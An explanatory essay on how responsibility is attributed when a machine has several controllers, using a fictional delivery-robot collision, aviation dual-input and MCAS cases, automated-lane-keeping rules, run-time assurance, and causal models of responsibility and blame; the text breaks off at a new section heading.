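# When a machine says another controller did it: attributing actions between overlapping controllers

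## The claim that another controller did it, and what has to be decided

Many machines act under more than one controller, meaning any process, human or machine, that can select the actions a body or system carries out. A car may have a driver and an autopilot, and a robot may have a route planner and an emergency system. A language model may continue from words that somebody else has written into its output. When such a machine does harm, one of its controllers, or the people behind that controller, can claim that the action was not their own because another controller was in charge. This claim is called a disclaimer. Judging it requires attribution, which means deciding whether an action counts as a particular party's, and this draws on control engineering, the philosophy of responsibility and the law of liability.

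An invented accident illustrates the difficulty. A delivery robot drives itself along footpaths. A program called the planner chooses its route and speed, and a separate safety process monitors for danger and can take over the wheels. The planner enters a passage at 1.5 metres per second where the limit is 1.0. At 2.0 seconds the safety process takes over and swerves. At 3.1 seconds the robot hits a pedestrian, and at 4.0 seconds control returns to the planner, which reports that the safety process was in charge. At the speed limit the swerve would have been harmless, and braking instead of swerving would also have avoided the collision.

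The report is accurate but incomplete. At the moment of impact, the safety process was the acting controller, meaning the machine was carrying out its command. The planner was the overridden agent, meaning another controller had replaced its choice. But the safety process had controlled the wheels for only 1.1 seconds by then, and the robot was already moving at 1.5 times the speed limit when it took over.

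### What the disclaimer asserts

"The other controller was in charge" can mean any of four things, and each can be true while the others are false:

- I did not select the action (the selection claim).
- I could not have stopped it (the prevention claim).
- I did not know of it (the knowledge claim).
- I am not the one who answers for it (the answerability claim).

The selection claim looks like the easiest to check, but someone must first specify which action is at issue, because a disclaimer that is sound for one occurrence may be worthless for another. The claim is true of the swerve, since the planner issued no command to swerve. The planner did, however, select the entry at 1.5 metres per second. Neither controller selected the collision, which followed from what both of them did. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) builds its analysis on the formula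 "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O" and treats O as carefully as A. It separates the outputs of an AI system from the decisions, actions and omissions of people and institutions, and both from consequences such as a collision or an injury.

The answer to the prevention claim depends on the time. From 2.0 seconds on, the planner could do nothing, assuming the design gives it no way to take the wheels back. Before that, it could have slowed to 1.0, which would have been enough. In the preprint of *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) work through a fictitious ship accident with the same structure. An operator on shore sees that an uncrewed vessel is on course to hit another ship. Before the operator can act, the link fails, the vessel switches to autonomous operation, and its collision-avoidance system, whose cameras are crusted with salt, does not classify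 the other ship in time. Porter and colleagues find that the failure to send a control signal is not morally attributable to the operator, who had no practical means of sending one. They also ask whether the operator could have raised an alarm with the other crew. If so, keeping silent is a separate omission that the broken link does not excuse.

A program "knows" something, in the modest sense used here, if the information has reached it in a form it can use. The planner may have received no signal that the safety process was about to act, or none that the manoeuvre would be a swerve. The facts leave open whether its map contained the speed limit. This is worth finding out, because if the limit was missing, the inquiry would turn to whoever supplied the map. The test is wider for people, who on Porter and colleagues' account must also answer for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen.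 Not knowing about this particular swerve therefore does little to excuse the engineers who put the planner and the safety process into one robot, if they could have foreseen that such a swerve would go wrong above the limit.

The answerability claim concerns standing, while the rest of the disclaimer concerns events. *What's my role?*, a 2024 paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, allows that an actor can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The usual example is an employer who owes compensation for an employee's wrong, even if the employer did not choose the act, did not know of it and had no chance to stop it.

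### Four senses of "responsible"

Much of the confusion in these disputes comes from the word "responsible". Porter and colleagues, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four senses of the word: causal, role, legal liability and moral.

An actor is causally responsible for an occurrence if it is a cause of it. Porter and colleagues do not require it to be the only cause or the most important one. They suggest the NESS test, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The robot's speed, the swerve and the pedestrian's position make up such a set. If the speed had been 1.0, or the robot had braked instead of swerving, the remaining conditions would not have produced a collision. Both controllers were therefore causes of it. The selection claim bears on causal responsibility, but it establishes less than the planner's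 report suggests, because the planner is still a cause of the collision even though the claim rules it out as the source of the swerve. The test does not measure how much each controller contributed.

Role-responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues hold that an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties. On this view, the planner has the task of keeping to the limit and the safety process has the task of avoiding collisions, while the duties lie with the people and firms that set those tasks. The answerability claim is in part a claim about roles ("this was never my job"). The prevention claim matters too, because the holder of a role must be able to perform it in practice. Porter and colleagues give the example of a human expected to take over an automated vehicle instantaneously, which they consider unrealistic.

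Legal liability means exposure to punishment or an order to pay compensation. Criminal liability generally requires both the prohibited conduct and a mental element such as intention, recklessness or knowledge, so the selection and knowledge claims can each defeat a charge. Some regulatory offences don't require the mental element, and the knowledge claim is a much weaker defence to those. In a civil action for negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind within the scope of the duty. The answerability claim matters most in these actions, usually as a denial that any duty existed or that the defendant was the one who breached it.

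Moral responsibility has two layers in this scheme. An occurrence is morally attributable to an actor who was a cause of it, could practically have chosen not to be, and knew or could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. The selection, prevention and knowledge claims match these conditions almost one for one, which may be why a disclaimer that makes all three sounds so complete. Accountability, the layer at which blame is deserved, also requires that the actor fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care. The answerability claim concerns this requirement. Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from both layers on the stated assumption that such systems cannot choose not to act as they do. Whether a machine can own an act in some weaker sense remains in dispute.

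In Porter and colleagues' scheme, causal responsibility is necessary for both liability and moral attributability, but never sufficient for either. Vicarious liability fits this scheme imperfectly because it holds one party liable for harm that another caused, but it still requires that somebody caused the harm.

Distinguishing these senses protects defendants as well as victims. A self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. Porter and colleagues accept that the safety driver was negligent, but point out that she alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures at the company. They adopt the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a wider failure because they were closest to it. For a person in that position, "I could not have stopped it" may be both true and a good defence. The same framework also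 exposes the opposite abuse, in which a firm blames the complexity and independence of its own system.

### Five ways of dividing control

How much a controller can truthfully deny depends on how the controllers share the machine. They can share it in at least five ways, and a single machine can use several of them.

In a handover, control passes from one controller to another, on request or by rule. The uncrewed ship, for example, switches to autonomous operation by rule when it loses its link. Only one controller acts at a time, so a good record can settle who was acting when. But the receiving controller also inherits the situation, and may take over a ship that is already on a collision course.

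Commands can also add up. Suppose a driver turns the steering wheel left with a torque of 3 newton-metres while a lane-keeping system applies 1 newton-metre to the right. The steering responds to the sum, 2 newton-metres to the left, which neither of them selected. Each can truthfully make the selection claim about the resulting movement, so the claim cannot help anyone decide between them.

The robot's accident involves a different arrangement, in which a filter overrides the controller. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a safety mechanism that sits between a primary controller and the machine. The primary controller produces a desired input, *u*<sub>des</sub>, and the mechanism uses this and the system's state to produce the actual input, *u*<sub>act</sub>. The mechanism tries to keep the system within its safety constraints and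 *u*<sub>act</sub> as close to *u*<sub>des</sub> as those constraints allow. A filter may therefore adjust a command without replacing it, in which case the overridden agent can disclaim only the difference between *u*<sub>des</sub> and *u*<sub>act</sub>.

The primary controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The pilot could truthfully have said that he didn't choose the pull-up, didn't know about it, and couldn't have stopped it.

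Some filters switch between whole controllers. In the Simplex architecture, as described in *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a high-performance controller does the ordinary driving, and a decision module switches to a high-assurance controller when it detects unsafe actions. According to *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), this design allows the ordinary controller to be too complex to verify, while the backup is simple enough to verify. The robot's safety process acts as both the decision module and the backup. It chose to take over at 2.0 seconds and then chose to swerve, and only the swerve is known to have been a mistake. The claim that "the safety process was in charge" doesn't distinguish between these two choices.

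Hobbs and colleagues also draw a distinction that applies to the planner's speeding. The *constraint set* contains every state in which the system is not currently violating a safety constraint. The *safe set* contains only those states in the constraint set from which a given controller can keep the system from violating one later. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything, so it is in the constraint set, but it cannot stop in time, so it is outside the safe set. The safe set depends on the controller. If only collisions count as violations, the robot at 2.0 seconds was safe under a controller that would brake and unsafe under one that would swerve. At 1.0 metre per second it would have been safe under either. The planner's speeding reduced the number of manoeuvres that would avoid a collision, and the safety process then chose to swerve, which would have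 worked at the lower speed.

Delegation to a sub-agent leaves the original controller further from the act. Typically, an AI agent coordinates a job and gives part of it to another agent. Both act on behalf of a human, the principal, and under that person's authority. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that delegating a task means assigning authority and responsibility as well as dividing up the work, and so involves accountability for the outcome. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists limits that can be attached to the delegated authority, such as an expiry time, a maximum length for the chain of delegation, or a condition that an email agent may read an employee's mailbox only inside the corporate network. Where such limits exist, investigators can at least ask whether the sub-agent exceeded them. They have less to work from when agents trigger one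 another without delegating. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which reports case studies of such systems, leaves open whether responsibility should lie with the owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the organisation that deployed the agents.

Finally, another party can insert output directly. A language model generates its reply piece by piece, computing each piece from all the preceding text, including the reply so far. Some software lets a developer write the start of the reply in the model's turn and have the model continue from there. This inserted text is called a prefill, and in a bare transcript it looks exactly like the model's writing. The selection claim can therefore be true even when the transcript contradicts it. Systems differ a good deal in whether they keep any other record of who controlled what.

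### The machine's disclaimer and the owner's

The planner's report that the wheels followed another process's commands between certain times is a claim about the robot's internal workings, which engineers can test against logs. When the company that operates the robot repeats the same words to the injured pedestrian, it is claiming that the pedestrian should seek redress elsewhere. This second claim can be false even if the planner's report is true.

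Porter and colleagues assume that no AI system has legal duties or bears liability. On that assumption, the answerability claim is trivially true of both the planner and the safety process. The change of control at 2.0 seconds therefore could not have moved liability from one program to the other, and the inquiry has to go on to the people and institutions that built, approved and ran the robot.

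Air Canada tried to disclaim responsibility for its chatbot after it gave a customer, Mr Moffatt, inaccurate information about a fare. The airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called the submission "remarkable" and rejected it because the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for what was on it. The airline had not explained its argument, and the tribunal had to interpret it, so the case is weak evidence of how a better-argued disclaimer would fare.

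California has since barred one version of this claim by statute. *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The bar took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Tech Legislation Roundup*, a summary by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. Defendants may still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. If the robot's operator had bought the safety process from a supplier, the operator could still argue in California that the supplier was at fault for a design that swerved where braking would have worked. The supplier could reply that the swerve was harmless at any speed the robot was allowed to travel.

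## Finding out which controller was acting

The operator and the supplier in the robot case can argue about the swerve only because they agree on a timeline, in which the planner set the speed and the safety process took control of the wheels at 2.0 seconds. After a real accident, someone has to reconstruct that timeline, listing for each moment what every controller commanded and what the machine did. How hard this is depends mostly on how the controllers share the machine and what its builders made it record.

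### Handover between a car and its driver

Automated lane keeping has unusually detailed rules on handover. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers systems that do the driving while active, steering, accelerating and braking for long periods without the driver's input. They operate at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

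When the system meets something it cannot handle, such as roadworks or a failed sensor, it issues a *transition demand*, a warning for the driver to take over. Within 4 seconds it must escalate the warning and add a signal the driver can feel, such as a vibration. If the driver still does nothing, the system starts a *minimum-risk manoeuvre*, which brings the car to a standstill, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². Except after a severe failure, it must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand began before starting this manoeuvre. At a steady 130 km/h the car covers about 360 metres in those 10 seconds, and it needs about 160 more to stop.

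The system remains the acting controller throughout this period. If the car hits something 8 seconds after the warning began and the driver has not touched the controls, the driver can truthfully say that the system was driving. The manufacturer cannot truthfully say that control passed when the warning sounded, but it can say that the driver ignored a request to take over. Who is responsible for the crash is a separate question, which some statutes settle by rule.

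A driver can take control from the lane-keeping system by pressing the off switch, by steering firmly enough, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a transition demand, taking hold of the wheel while watching the road is enough. But the system may reduce or suppress an input that it calculates would cause an imminent collision, and it may delay switching off during an emergency manoeuvre. In those cases, it overrides a driver who has done what normally takes control. Emergency braking and stability control also stay available after the lane-keeping system switches off, so a driver who has taken over may still be sharing control with them.

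Every car with such a system must carry a recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving. It makes an entry when the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand, suppresses a driver's input, or starts or ends an emergency manoeuvre. It also records minimum-risk manoeuvres, severe failures and detected collisions. When the system switches off, the entry includes how, so an investigator can tell whether the driver pressed the switch or steered against the system. These entries show whether the driver or the system had control, but not what either did with it. For that, investigators need the event data recorder that many cars also carry, which stores measurements such as speed around a crash. If a car has both recorders, the regulation requires that investigators can retrieve the Data Storage System's entries for at least the 30 seconds before the event data recorder triggered.

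This version of the regulation, the "01 series", took effect on 4 January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) lists its supplements up to June 2025. Just one of them concerns the recorder, and it only clarifies the entry for an abandoned lane change. The United Nations treaty register shows further amendments notified on 19 January 2026.

A separate regulation for fully automated driving, which makes a recorder compulsory, cannot bind anyone before the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved it and that it should take effect in about a month. However, the formal notification by the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

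Different UN rules cover ordinary driver assistance. Under the rules as printed in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025), such a system assists the driver but never replaces them. Responsibility for controlling the car therefore stays with the driver, even if the driver is right that the system was steering.

### Two pilots moving the same controls

On Airbus airliners each pilot has a sidestick, and no mechanical link joins the two. The flight computers add the two inputs and cap the total at what one stick could command alone. If full nose-up is +1, full nose-down is −1, and the pilots' inputs are *a* and *b*, the command is

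*c* = max(−1, min(1, *a* + *b*)).

Suppose the co-pilot pulls back to +0.6 while the captain pushes forward to −0.6. The inputs sum to zero, so the aircraft carries on as if neither had touched a stick, and each pilot finds it unresponsive. If the co-pilot pulls harder, to +0.8, the command becomes +0.2, a quarter of what the co-pilot asked for and in the opposite direction from what the captain asked for. If both pull to +0.7, the cap reduces the sum from 1.4 to 1. Investigators need a recording of both sticks because they could not tell cancelled inputs from two idle pilots by the aircraft's movement alone.

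Pilots cannot easily see each other's sidestick, and neither can feel the force the other applies. BEA's *Dual inputs*, an article by the French air accident investigators, explains that this is why Airbus provided a spoken and visual warning when both sticks move at once. A pilot can also hold down a priority button, which cuts out the other stick so that the aircraft responds to one stick instead of the sum of both. Inadvertent dual inputs still occur. ATSB's *Dual input alert during A321 go-around following long flare and lateral deviation* (2026), from the Australian investigators, describes one on a Jetstar flight that abandoned a landing at Sydney in June 2025.

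The Boeing 777 has conventional control columns that move together, so each pilot should feel what the other is doing. A mechanism can separate the columns in case one side jams. According to BEA, this happens when the pilots' opposing forces differ by 23 kg, and the aircraft then follows the average of the two column positions. Inputs of +0.8 and −0.6 would give +0.1, half the Airbus result.

BEA's *Serious incident to the Boeing 777 registered F-GSQJ operated by Air France* describes how this happened to flight 011 from New York as it approached Paris on 5 April 2022. The co-pilot was flying by hand with no view outside while the captain monitored. Surprised by the bank angle, the co-pilot broke off the approach. The captain, surprised when the nose rose quickly, pushed the other way. Both pilots then moved the controls for 53 seconds. The pitch controls were separated for 12 of those seconds,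 and the roll controls separated briefly twice. The crew recovered and landed on a second approach.

The pilots told air traffic control that the aircraft had not responded to their commands, as FLYING's *‘Serious Incident’ During Air France Approach Under Investigation* reported at the time. This in effect blamed the aircraft, but the investigators found no fault in the controls, according to FlightGlobal, and the changes in bank matched the co-pilot's own inputs. The pilots were probably sincere but mistaken. The National's *Air France pilots pulled in opposite directions in Paris landing scare* (2022), which draws on the preliminary report, adds that when they went over the event afterwards they still had not noticed the opposing inputs or the separated columns. The official accounts also need care because they disagree about the bank angle when the co-pilot broke off. Two BEA pages put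 it at 6°, while BEA's *Other reports* puts it at about 0.5° to the right.

Air France afterwards searched five years of flight data for similar events. BEA reports that the airline found no other separation of the controls, but it did find dual inputs on its 777s at a rate of 0.4 per 1,000 flights in 2022. The rate of reported events on its Airbus fleet was almost the same, at 0.44, yet pilots reported a much larger share of the Airbus events. According to BEA, this is because the Airbus warning prompts crews to report. If so, when a crew doesn't mention a dual input on an aircraft without the warning, that is only weak evidence that none occurred.

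When the control columns separate on the ATR 72, a smaller airliner, each column moves only the half of the elevator on its own side, and the pilots cannot reconnect them in flight. On a Virgin Australia Regional flight in 2014, the captain took hold of the controls without saying so, and the co-pilot, who didn't realise this, pushed the other way. The manoeuvre overloaded the aircraft, badly damaged its tail and injured a member of the cabin crew. Once the columns have separated, an investigator can assign each half of the elevator to one pilot, but the aircraft's movement still results from both.

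### Automatic systems that take over

Engineers who build a Simplex machine first calculate the *recovery region*, the safe set of its simple backup controller. For some backups this region is an ellipsoid consisting of the states *x* for which *x*ᵀ*Px* ≤ 1, where the matrix *P* comes from the proof that the backup is stable. In each control cycle, the complex controller proposes a command and a decision module predicts the resulting state. If *x*ᵀ*Px* for that state is 0.97, the command goes through, but if it is 1.04, the backup acts instead.

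A Simplex machine can therefore log the commands that both controllers proposed, the predicted value, and the module's choice. An investigator could use this log to determine which controller was acting in each cycle and why the module switched, but not whether the engineers had calculated the recovery region correctly. In the robot's case, the investigator could tell whether the safety process took over because of a correct prediction, but would still have to find out why the backup swerved.

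The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, is designed to intervene much later. It continually projects the path the aircraft would follow in an automatic recovery, compares this with a terrain map, and acts only when the last chance to recover is about to pass. This keeps it from interfering with pilots who are flying low on purpose. It also means that the danger arises while another controller is flying the aircraft, as in the student pilot's dive in 2016.

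On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) issued the dangerous commands, and the pilots tried to correct them. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large tail surface that carries the elevators, while the pilots' columns moved the elevators. False readings from a single sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

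The pilots could interrupt MCAS with switches that moved the stabiliser the other way, but MCAS could start again five seconds after they released the switches. This happened more than twenty times on the Lion Air flight. Command of the stabiliser alternated between the pilots and MCAS, while the pilots were also using the elevators. Asking who was in charge at impact is not useful here, because the answer could have changed if the crash had come a few seconds earlier or later. However, the flight recorder stored the pilots' stabiliser commands separately from the automatic ones, so investigators could tell whether the pilots or the automatic system had commanded each movement. The Lion Air pilots also had a strong claim that they did not know about MCAS, since Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Boeing's revised version compares two sensors and acts only once for each high reading.

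### How far back to look

A full timeline takes work, so regulators and companies often check only whether the system was on within a fixed period before the crash. The answer can depend on the length of that period.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system, or a "Level 2" system that assists a driver, was in use at impact or within the 30 seconds before it. The requirement is in NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which has been in effect since 16 June 2025 and covers fewer crashes than its predecessor. Consumer Reports objected in *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* that a Level 2 crash no longer counts if the only qualifying consequence is that the car needed towing. The order was due to expire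 in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to replace it with a permanent rule, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving*. In 2026 NHTSA applied to reinstate its approval to collect the reports for three years, according to its *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*.

In its published safety statistics, Tesla counts a crash against Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, if Autopilot was on at any time in the 5 seconds before impact. The regulator's 2022 study of Tesla crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles found that, on average, Autopilot had released control less than one second before impact. A count based only on whether Autopilot was on at impact would have left out many of those crashes.

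The finding doesn't establish that Autopilot was switching itself off to avoid blame, as some critics suspected. A driver who brakes or grabs the wheel at the last moment also ends Autopilot's control, and an average doesn't show why control ended in a particular crash. Tesla's own 5-second rule would count most of these crashes anyway, but that rule governs the company's statistics and doesn't stop Tesla from arguing in court that the driver was in charge.

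None of these rules applies to a delivery robot on a footpath, but we can try the same periods on its timeline. We start timing when the robot enters the passage and assume the planner has already been driving for at least half a minute.

| Period before the collision | Part of the timeline | Planner in command | Safety process in command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | −26.9 to 3.1 s | 28.9 s | 1.1 s |
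| 5 seconds | −1.9 to 3.1 s | 3.9 s | 1.1 s |
| 1 second | 2.1 to 3.1 s | none | 1.0 s |

The two longer periods include the planner, but the shortest does not, because the planner lost control 1.1 seconds before the collision. Someone who counted only the last second would miss the planner's control by a tenth of a second and find that the safety process had acted alone. A 2-second period would include the planner but would still be misleading, because it would begin at the 1.1-second mark, after the planner had entered the passage at 1.5 metres per second.

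Long periods have the opposite fault. A driver who took control 25 seconds before a crash, travelling at 90 km/h, has driven 625 metres since and may have made every mistake that mattered. This is a reasonable objection to treating a report under the US order as a finding against the automated system. The order is meant to collect crashes that may deserve investigation, and a long period suits that purpose. No fixed period works for attribution, because it has to reach back to whichever decision is in dispute. The table's figures for time in command do not measure blame, which juries in Autopilot cases have had to divide on other grounds.

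### How a record can mislead

A record can show accurately what command was given without showing what the person intended. A lane-keeping recorder logs a steering override when the driver's input exceeds a set force for a set time. The driver may have decided to take over or may have flinched. The threshold is meant to screen out accidental inputs, so the entry is some evidence of a decision, but not proof. The size and length of an input can also help indicate intent. In a 2006 analysis summarised by BEA, Airbus divided dual inputs into accidental ones, brief adjustments to the flight path, and instinctive reactions to something unexpected, and found that the instinctive ones were larger and lasted longer.

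A program's nearest equivalent to an intention is the command it proposed. A recorder can store that command, but many logs contain only the one the machine carried out. If the robot's log is like this, nobody can tell from it whether the planner was about to brake at 2.0 seconds or continue at full speed. The missing command might have been the best evidence for either the planner's owner or the pedestrian's lawyer.

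Clock errors matter because overrides can be very short. The United Nations lane-keeping regulation requires times accurate only to within 1.0 second. If the robot's recorder met only that standard, and the errors in two entries were independent, the true gap of 1.1 seconds between the takeover and the collision could be recorded as anything from −0.9 to 3.1 seconds. A negative gap would put the collision before the takeover and make the planner appear to be the acting controller. An error that large is unlikely with one recorder and one clock, and the regulation requires entries with the same timestamp to show their order.

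Separate logs are more dangerous. If the safety process keeps its own log on a clock that runs 1.2 seconds ahead, it will record the takeover at 3.2 seconds, while the planner's log records the collision at 3.1. Someone who merged the two logs without correcting the offset would wrongly conclude that the planner was driving when the robot hit the pedestrian. An investigator can correct the offset by finding an event that appears in both logs, such as the jolt of the collision, and shifting one log until the two entries coincide.

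Finally, the party that keeps the log often has an interest in what it contains. The lane-keeping regulation requires protection against tampering and a standard port for reading the data, but it leaves the access instructions to the manufacturer and lets the recorder overwrite its oldest entries when full. Under the US order, the companies involved file the reports. Industry also has a say in what triggers a recording. *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026), a paper by OICA and CLEPA, trade bodies for vehicle makers and parts suppliers, argues that sudden deceleration and some other triggers are unreliable signs of a crash. This may well be right, since a recorder that is triggered by every hard stop could fill up with irrelevant data. But no detailed recording is made if the trigger never fires, so regulators should test the claim on data that the manufacturers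 did not select.

In the robot's case, the planner's report that the safety process was in charge presumably comes from a log kept by the planner's owner. If another firm supplied the safety process, that firm has the opposite interest, so its log is the natural one to compare. The motor controller's record of the commands it received would be better still, provided neither firm could edit it.

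## Working out what each controller contributed to the outcome

Even a complete timeline doesn't show which commands made a difference. Investigators also have to ask whether the harm would still have happened if a given command had been different. If the harm would not have happened without the command, the command was a but-for cause. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) calls this test one of the fundamental definitions of causation in law.

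The planner's speed and the swerve were both but-for causes of the delivery robot's accident, so neither controller's owner can deny its own fault by pointing to the other's.

### Where the but-for test fails

The test goes wrong when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. Suppose that at 1.5 metres per second the robot would have hit the pedestrian even if it had braked, and that by swerving it would have hit them at any speed. The planner's owner can say that slowing down would have changed nothing, the supplier of the safety process can say the same about braking, and both are right. The two faults pass the test together but not individually, so the test is no use to someone who has to judge each fault separately.

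One command can also pre-empt another. Suppose the planner had scheduled the same swerve for 2.1 seconds, but the safety process triggered it earlier. Without the safety process, the planner would have swerved and the robot would still have hit the pedestrian. By this test, therefore, the safety process did not contribute to the collision, although its command turned the wheels. The planner did not contribute either, since removing a command that never reached the wheels changes nothing.

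The but-for test can count too many failures to intervene as causes, or too few. If a remote operator was watching and had a stop button, the operator's inaction was a but-for cause, but so was the inaction of every engineer who could have logged in and stopped the robot, and of a passer-by who could have shouted. If two operators had to press the button together and neither did, each can say that pressing it alone would have been useless. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a definition of causation that takes account of what is normal. This could separate the operator, whose job was to press the button, from the passer-by, who had no such job. The drawback is that deciding what caused the outcome then depends partly on a judgement about roles.

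### Writing the accident as equations

A structural causal model makes the imagined changes precise. It has a set of variables and an equation that calculates each one from other variables or background conditions. For the robot, let *S* = 1 if the planner enters above the speed limit and 0 if it doesn't. Let *W* = 1 if the safety process swerves and 0 if it brakes, and let *C* = 1 if there is a collision and 0 if there isn't. If the collision needs both faults, then *C* = *S* × *W*. If either fault alone is enough, then *C* = max(*S*, *W*). To find out what would have happened if the robot had braked, we replace the equation for *W* with *W* = 0 and solve the other equations again.

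Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use such models to state a definition of actual cause that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. A factor is a cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. There is some setting of the other variables, called a contingency, under which changing the factor removes the outcome. With the factor left as it was, the outcome must still occur under that contingency, even if we put any of the variables on the path from factor to outcome back to their actual values.
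3. No smaller part of the factor would meet the second condition by itself.

The but-for test does not consider contingencies. If either fault alone was enough to produce the collision, we can suppose that the robot braked instead of swerving. The collision then depends on the speed, so the speed is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is the swerve.

The pre-emption case needs two more variables, one for whether each controller's swerve command reached the wheels. The planner's command reaches them only if the safety process's command does not. In the accident the planner's command never reached the wheels, so we hold that variable at 0 and remove the safety process's command. The collision disappears, which makes the safety process's command a cause. The planner's scheduled command would matter only if the safety process had not issued its command. In that scenario, the second condition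 lets us return "the planner's command reached the wheels" to its actual value, 0, and there is no collision, so the scheduled command is not a cause. An investigator needs a log of executed commands as well as proposed ones to reach this result.

### Degrees of responsibility

This definition only sorts factors into causes and non-causes. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other variables that must change to make the factor decisive. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter is decisive and scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote is decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6.

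The robot's collision needed both the speed and the swerve. Changing either one would have prevented it, so *k* = 0 and each scores 1. If either alone had been enough, we would have to remove one before changing the other made a difference, so *k* = 1 and each would score 1/2.

The scores add up to 2 in the first case and 1 in the second, and the eleven voters' scores add up to 11/6. They don't need to add up to 1, because the degree measures how close a factor came to being decisive. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, instead divides a fixed amount of responsibility by averaging the difference each party makes over every order in which the parties could join. It gives each of the robot's controllers 1/2 in both versions of the accident, so it doesn't show whether either controller could have prevented the collision by itself.

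*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) explains that the degree of responsibility can be used to compare different models, while a Shapley-type value compares the parties within one model. Suppose preventing some harm requires controller 3 and either controller 1 or controller 2. All three have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although only controller 3 is indispensable. The Shapley value gives controller 3 a share of 2/3 and the others 1/6 each.

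The degree also ignores the size of a contribution. Chockler and Halpern suggest correcting this with weights, and give the example of two people who dump 900 and 100 pounds of garbage on a porch that can bear 999. By their own definition, each person scores 1 with or without weights, because each load was decisive, although they give both unweighted scores as 1/2. Weights separate the two only if either load alone would have been enough. If the porch could bear only 99 pounds, the weighted scores would be 0.9 and 0.1. Weights therefore don't help a planner's owner who argues that the robot was only slightly too fast, because the speed was decisive in the actual accident.

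### How each side can choose its variables

The scores depend on which variables go into the model, and Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this choice may not be obvious. The supplier of the safety process could offer a model in which the process can only swerve or do nothing. Suppose doing nothing at 1.5 metres per second would also have led to a collision. In this model the swerve makes no difference and scores 0, while the planner's speed scores 1. If the pedestrian's lawyer adds braking as a third option, the swerve scores 1 again.

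The planner's owner could split the speeding into separate variables. Suppose the limit was missing from the map, a setting also let the planner ignore limits, and either fault alone would have produced the same speed. Each fault then scores 1/2. If one firm caused both faults, the lawyer can combine them into a single variable, the firm's failure to keep the robot to the limit, which scores 1.

The parties can also argue over which contingencies are reasonable. In the pre-emption case, the safety process scores 1 only if we may imagine that the planner's scheduled swerve fails to reach the wheels after the safety process stays out. If an expert rules this out as unrealistic, we have to imagine instead that the planner never scheduled the swerve, which counts as one change and lowers the score to 1/2.

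The scores are still not arbitrary, because they follow by calculation once the parties agree on the variables and equations. If the parties then disagree about a score, they are disagreeing about whether the safety process could have braked, which engineers can test.

### What the controller believed

The scores so far don't depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge with a separate measure, the degree of blame, which is the average degree of responsibility over all the situations the agent considered possible before acting, weighted by their probabilities. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and none of them knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

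Suppose the planner's engineers thought that entering a passage at 1.5 metres per second had a 1% chance of leading to a swerve that hit someone, and could do no other harm. The speed scores 1 in the situations where that happens, so their degree of blame is 0.01. If the supplier's manual warned that swerves were dangerous above the limit, perhaps they should have put the chance at 20%, which would raise their degree of blame to 0.2. The formula doesn't specify which beliefs to use. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used what the agent believed, what it should have believed, and what it believed afterwards.

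### A human's share in an aided decision

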